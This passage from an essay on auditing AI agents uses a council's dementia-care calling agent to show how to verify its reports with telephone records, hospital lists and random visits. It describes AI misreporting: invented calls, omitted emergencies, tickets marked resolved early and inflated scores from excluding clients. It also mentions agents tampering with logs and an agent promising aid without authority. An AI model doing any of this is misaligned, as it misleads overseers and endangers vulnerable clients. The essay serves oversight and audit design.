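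### How far the comparison with care providers goes

Suppose a council hires an agent to arrange care for 100 people with dementia who live at home. The agent phones each of them twice a month, books carers and transport, and gets help if something is wrong. At the end of the month it reports 200 welfare calls and five emergencies.

Simpler services of this kind already exist. Talking Buddy, developed by the South Korean company Naver Cloud, checks on tens of thousands of older people who live alone, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Brothers Judd Blog's *Being Seen* (2026). One of them, 70-year-old Chung Yun-hee, told Talking Buddy she was too sick to talk and hung up. A team soon came to her home, and within hours she had surgery for an acute hernia, according to La Tercera's *Siento que no me han olvidado*.

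Like a nursing home, the council's agent writes the record by which others judge it. The council will probably renew the contract if the results look good. The agent's training may also have used rewards, and Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that such training can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward. The clients may never see the monthly report, and many could not remember the calls well enough to correct it.

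The contract determines which errors help the seller. The seller benefits when the agent leaves emergencies out if the council prefers quiet months, and from false alarms if the council pays for each emergency caught.

The comparison fails in other respects. Software can record every call, message and booking the agent makes, word for word, which no nursing home could do for its nurses. A fault in a model can also affect every client of every council that uses it, whereas a careless nurse affects the residents on her own shift. Councils that use the same model can therefore share some of the checking. If 50 councils use the same version and each checks six calls at random, together they have checked 300. Each council would still have to look for faults in its own setup, such as an outdated list of phone numbers.

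Nursing homes and AI agents also misreport for different reasons. A nursing home's owner wants to make a profit, so a large enough fine can make lying unprofitable. An agent has no money to lose, and its false reports may come from its training or from losing track of what it did. The council should therefore penalize the company that sells the agent, because the company can fix or withdraw it.

### Checking the 200 calls

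The telephone company's records show the number, time and length of each call, so a call the agent invented will have no match. If a share f of the logged calls are false, a random sample of n calls will miss all of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To have at least a 95 percent chance of finding one, the council needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f)

| Share of logged calls that are false | Calls to check |
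| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The last figure is more than the 200 calls in the log because the formula assumes a log so long that drawing one call doesn't change the odds for the next. In a log of 200 calls with two false entries, 155 checks would be enough, but that is so many that the council might as well check all 200. It could also pool two months and draw 299 calls from 400. Pooling only makes sense if the agent stayed the same, so the council should start a new pool whenever the developer updates the model.

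If a random sample of 59 calls turns up no false ones, that suggests fewer than 5 percent of all the calls are false, but the log could still contain several invented calls. If the agent invented both of its calls to one client, the sample would miss them both about half the time. Checking one call per client takes 100 checks, but it finds every client the agent never phoned.

A computer could match all 200 calls to the telephone company's records in seconds, so sampling matters more for slower checks, such as listening to recordings. The records can show that a line was open for four minutes, but not that the client was listening, since the client may have put the receiver down after ten seconds without hanging up.

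Talking Buddy once offered, without authority, to send bags of rice to a resident who was short of money. The call would look like any other in the telephone records. Someone who listened to it would notice the promise and could then check whether any rice had been ordered. A client with dementia might forget the offer, or might not go shopping because she thought rice was coming.

### Finding the missing emergencies

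To find emergencies the agent left out, the council needs a list that the agent did not make. Suppose hospitals recorded 12 emergencies among the same 100 people that month, including all five the agent reported. The agent's reporting rate would be 5 ÷ 12, or 42 percent, which is lower than the average nursing home's rate for serious falls.

The council should compare individual events and not just totals. If only three of the five emergencies the agent reported were on the hospitals' list, the reporting rate would be 25 percent. The other two might be false alarms, or a paramedic might have treated the clients at home.

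One month is also too short to judge the agent precisely. With 12 emergencies, its underlying reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 72 percent. A year at the same pace would include 144 emergencies, and if the agent reported 60 of them, the range would narrow to roughly 34 to 50 percent.

Recordings could help explain the seven missing emergencies, whereas researchers studying nursing homes could rarely tell what the staff had known. If a client said her chest hurt and the agent then talked about the weather, it failed to recognize the danger. If it called an ambulance but left the emergency out of its report, its reporting was at fault. A client who fell a week after her last call could not have told the agent about the fall during that call, but an agent that arranges her care should have found out when the next carer arrived at an empty house.

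### When silence counts as success

If a client doesn't answer a welfare call, she may be in the garden, or she may have collapsed in the kitchen. An agent that records "no problems reported" treats her silence as a good outcome, and some customer-service products treat customers' silence the same way.

Intercom charges businesses $0.99 for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second kind an "assumed resolution" and charges for it even if the customer left in frustration. If a business has Fin collect more details before handing customers to a person, a conversation also counts as resolved when the customer asks for a person and then stops replying.

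Intercom has some safeguards. It does not charge if Fin detects the frustration and hands the customer to a person, or if Fin's last message was a question the customer never answered. It also cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, even in a later billing period.

Other sellers wait for a fixed period. SparrowDesk counts a conversation as resolved after 24 hours of silence. Zendesk waits 72 hours, then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent solved the problem. Conversations that pass are labeled "verified", and those that fail are labeled "contained". This is better than relying on silence alone because the model may detect a complaint that the agent missed. But it reads only the conversation, so it cannot tell whether a promised refund arrived.

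A customer may also give up on the chat and send an email instead. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a post on Intercom's user forum, evidueMaker (2026), who was considering building a product to do this, asked whether anyone had compared Fin's resolved conversations with email and phone records. One user who had done a few audits replied that, out of about 2,000 conversations a month, there were typically only a handful that Fin counted as resolved while the customer was still struggling. The user said most of those customers had either not followed Fin's directions or had left and come back through another channel. Another user suggested checking promised refunds against the billing system.

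On the forum, bosbeest complained in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* that Intercom charged for wrong answers that the business's own staff had corrected before the customer could ask for a person. A worse example appears in the Reddit posts that Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected in *Babysitting AI Agents*. A user who had measured an agent by how fast it resolved support tickets wrote that it learned to mark them as resolved before customers had confirmed anything.

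These are anecdotes, and none of them gives a reliable error rate. But silence could well be a fair guide in ordinary customer service, because many people whose problem remains unsolved will come back. Let s be the share of problems the agent solves and r the chance that someone with an unsolved problem returns. If everyone else stays silent, the agent's recorded success rate is

recorded success = s + (1 − s)(1 − r)

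| Who the agent serves | Agent that solves 90% of problems | Agent that solves 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers, if 70% return when a problem is unsolved | 93% | 65% |
| People with dementia, if 5% do | 99.5% | 97.5% |

A business with ordinary customers would quickly see that the second agent was worse, but the council would see nearly perfect scores for both. The bad agent would even score higher with the council's clients than the good one does with ordinary customers. The council should therefore treat an unanswered welfare call as unfinished until somebody has reached the client.

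### Care records that AI tools write

AI tools also help to write official records about people in care. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) report in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* that dozens of English councils are piloting tools that record, transcribe and summarize social workers' meetings. The main attraction is less paperwork. Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the tools could give social workers much more time with the people in their care, but that the consequences could be serious if nobody reviews the notes properly.

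The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied AI transcription tools in social work in 2025. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organization that advises on social-care law. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute warned of bias and of "hallucinations", details that the tool makes up, and called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch". From these interviews, the institute could identify risks but could not measure how often the notes are wrong.

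A social worker is much better placed to catch such errors than a client with dementia, because she was at the meeting, sees the draft and can correct it. She also has a reason to correct it. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for mistakes in the notes. But Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers' views of how reliable the tools are, and of what human checking means, "vary significantly". Careful checking also takes up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

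The public seems to care whether someone checks an AI summary. In an experiment described in slides from CELCIS, a Scottish center for children's care, researchers randomly assigned 1,127 carers to one of three scenarios. The social worker either wrote the notes herself, used an AI summary she had checked, or used one nobody had checked. The carers were fairly happy with the checked summary and strongly disliked the unchecked one.

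The experiment measured what people thought of the process, so it cannot show whether checked notes are accurate. A carer who reads the final notes cannot tell how closely the social worker read the draft. The social worker's employer could find out more by keeping each draft to compare with the final version. If she has approved 50 drafts in a row without changing a word, someone should check a few of them against the recordings.

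### Who holds the log, and who speaks for the client

A complete log is useful only if nobody can secretly change it. OpenAI's agents tested ways to tamper with their logs during the Hugging Face break-in, so the council's agent should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them. The seller also has reason to discard embarrassing records, so a copy of the log should go straight to the council, or to an auditor it chooses, as the agent works.

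Checkwell Call, an American service whose AI agent phones older people every day, sends relatives a text message and an email after each call. It keeps transcripts and recordings in an online portal for carers, according to Black Enterprise's *‘Checkwell Call’ Is A Black-Owned Business That Uses AI* (2026). A daughter who can open both the message and the recording can compare the message with what her mother said, which most relatives of nursing-home residents cannot do. But the same company supplies both, so for an independent check she could look at the list of calls on her mother's phone.

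Whoever judges the agent also has to ask someone how the service is working, and neither the agent nor its seller should choose that person. A relative usually knows the client best but may live far away. A paid carer sees whether lunch arrived, but she may depend on the agent for her bookings. For clients without a suitable relative, the council could pay an independent visitor.

Whoever answers will need specific questions. "Did the taxi come on Tuesday?" will get a more useful answer than "Are you happy with the service?" Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an AI agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific failure of the kind being studied. Without prompting, the users mentioned 14 of the 23 types of failure on the researchers' list. When they were shown examples, it turned out that each of the 23 had happened to at least one of them. These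 users were mostly software engineers and researchers, so we shouldn't expect a busy daughter to do better.

The same users rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, and some were imagining one they had never experienced. But if they are right, relatives would be most likely to miss the most severe failures, so the council should not be reassured by a lack of complaints.

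### Exclusions and good scores

An agent that can decide which clients count can improve its score without helping anyone. Suppose it may drop people it classifies as "unreachable", and four of the seven unreported emergencies happened to people it had dropped. Its reporting rate would rise from 5 of 12 (about 42 percent) to 5 of 8 (62.5 percent). Nursing homes did much the same when they added schizophrenia diagnoses. The exclusion may be more dangerous here, because a client who has stopped answering the phone may be the one who needs help most.

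The council should fix the list of clients at the start of each month. It could remove someone who has died or moved into a nursing home, but only if a record from a source other than the agent confirms the death or move. It should publish the score together with the number of people removed.

High reported scores are a poor reason to check an agent less. An agent that reports no emergencies may have had a quiet month, or may have missed every emergency that occurred. If the council relaxed its checks on the agents with the best reports, it would repeat the weakness in CMS's shorter inspections for five-star homes. It would give the least scrutiny to the agents that left the most out of their reports.

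The results of past checks are a better guide. If the council had found no false entries in 299 random calls, and the agent had reported nearly all of the hospitals' emergencies for a year, the council could reasonably check fewer calls. It should still check a small random sample that the agent cannot predict, and return to full checking after any update to the model.

### Cost, privacy and outcomes that leave no record

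Listening to every call would take as long as having a person make them, which would defeat the purpose of using the agent. Talking Buddy's calls last two to five minutes. At five minutes each, listening to all 200 would take nearly 17 hours, while a sample of 59 would take about five. Large services can check a smaller share of their calls, because a sample of 299 is enough to detect a 1 percent rate of false entries whether the log has 3,000 calls or 300,000.

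The objection about privacy is harder to answer, because the recordings that would expose a false report also contain private conversations. Viranda and Wang (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, had 80 older adults use a voice agent at home for three days. The participants' expectations about sharing depended on the type of data and who would receive it. Some products already make such distinctions. Users of Hyodol, a talking doll that South Korean authorities give to older people, consent to share certain recordings about their sleep, mood, meals and pain with welfare workers, according to The Straits Times' *AI dolls bring comfort to lonely seniors in ageing South Korea*.

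The council can start with the least intrusive checks, such as telephone records, which contain no conversation. A hospital could also compare its own list of emergencies with the agent's and tell the council only how many were missing from the agent's list. Listening to recordings requires consent, and if a client cannot give it, someone with the legal authority would have to decide. The agent should not collect these consents itself, because nobody will hear the calls of any client it records as refusing.

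Some outcomes leave no outside record. If the agent reports that a client ate the lunch it ordered, no hospital or telephone company can confirm it. But the council can create a record by sending a visitor to ten randomly chosen clients each month, soon after lunch. If 5 percent of the agent's lunch reports were false, 120 visits over a year would have a 99.8 percent chance of finding at least one false report.

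Loneliness is harder to measure, though easing it is one of Talking Buddy's purposes. Chung said the calls make her feel that somebody is paying attention to her, but a client with dementia may not remember a call an hour later, even if it cheered her up. The council should not pay the seller according to the agent's estimate of how lonely its clients are. A flat fee, like the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of the builder, would remove the reward for inflating that estimate. To find out whether the calls help, the council could offer them first to a randomly chosen half of the people on its waiting list. Interviewers who do not know who received the calls could then visit both halves.
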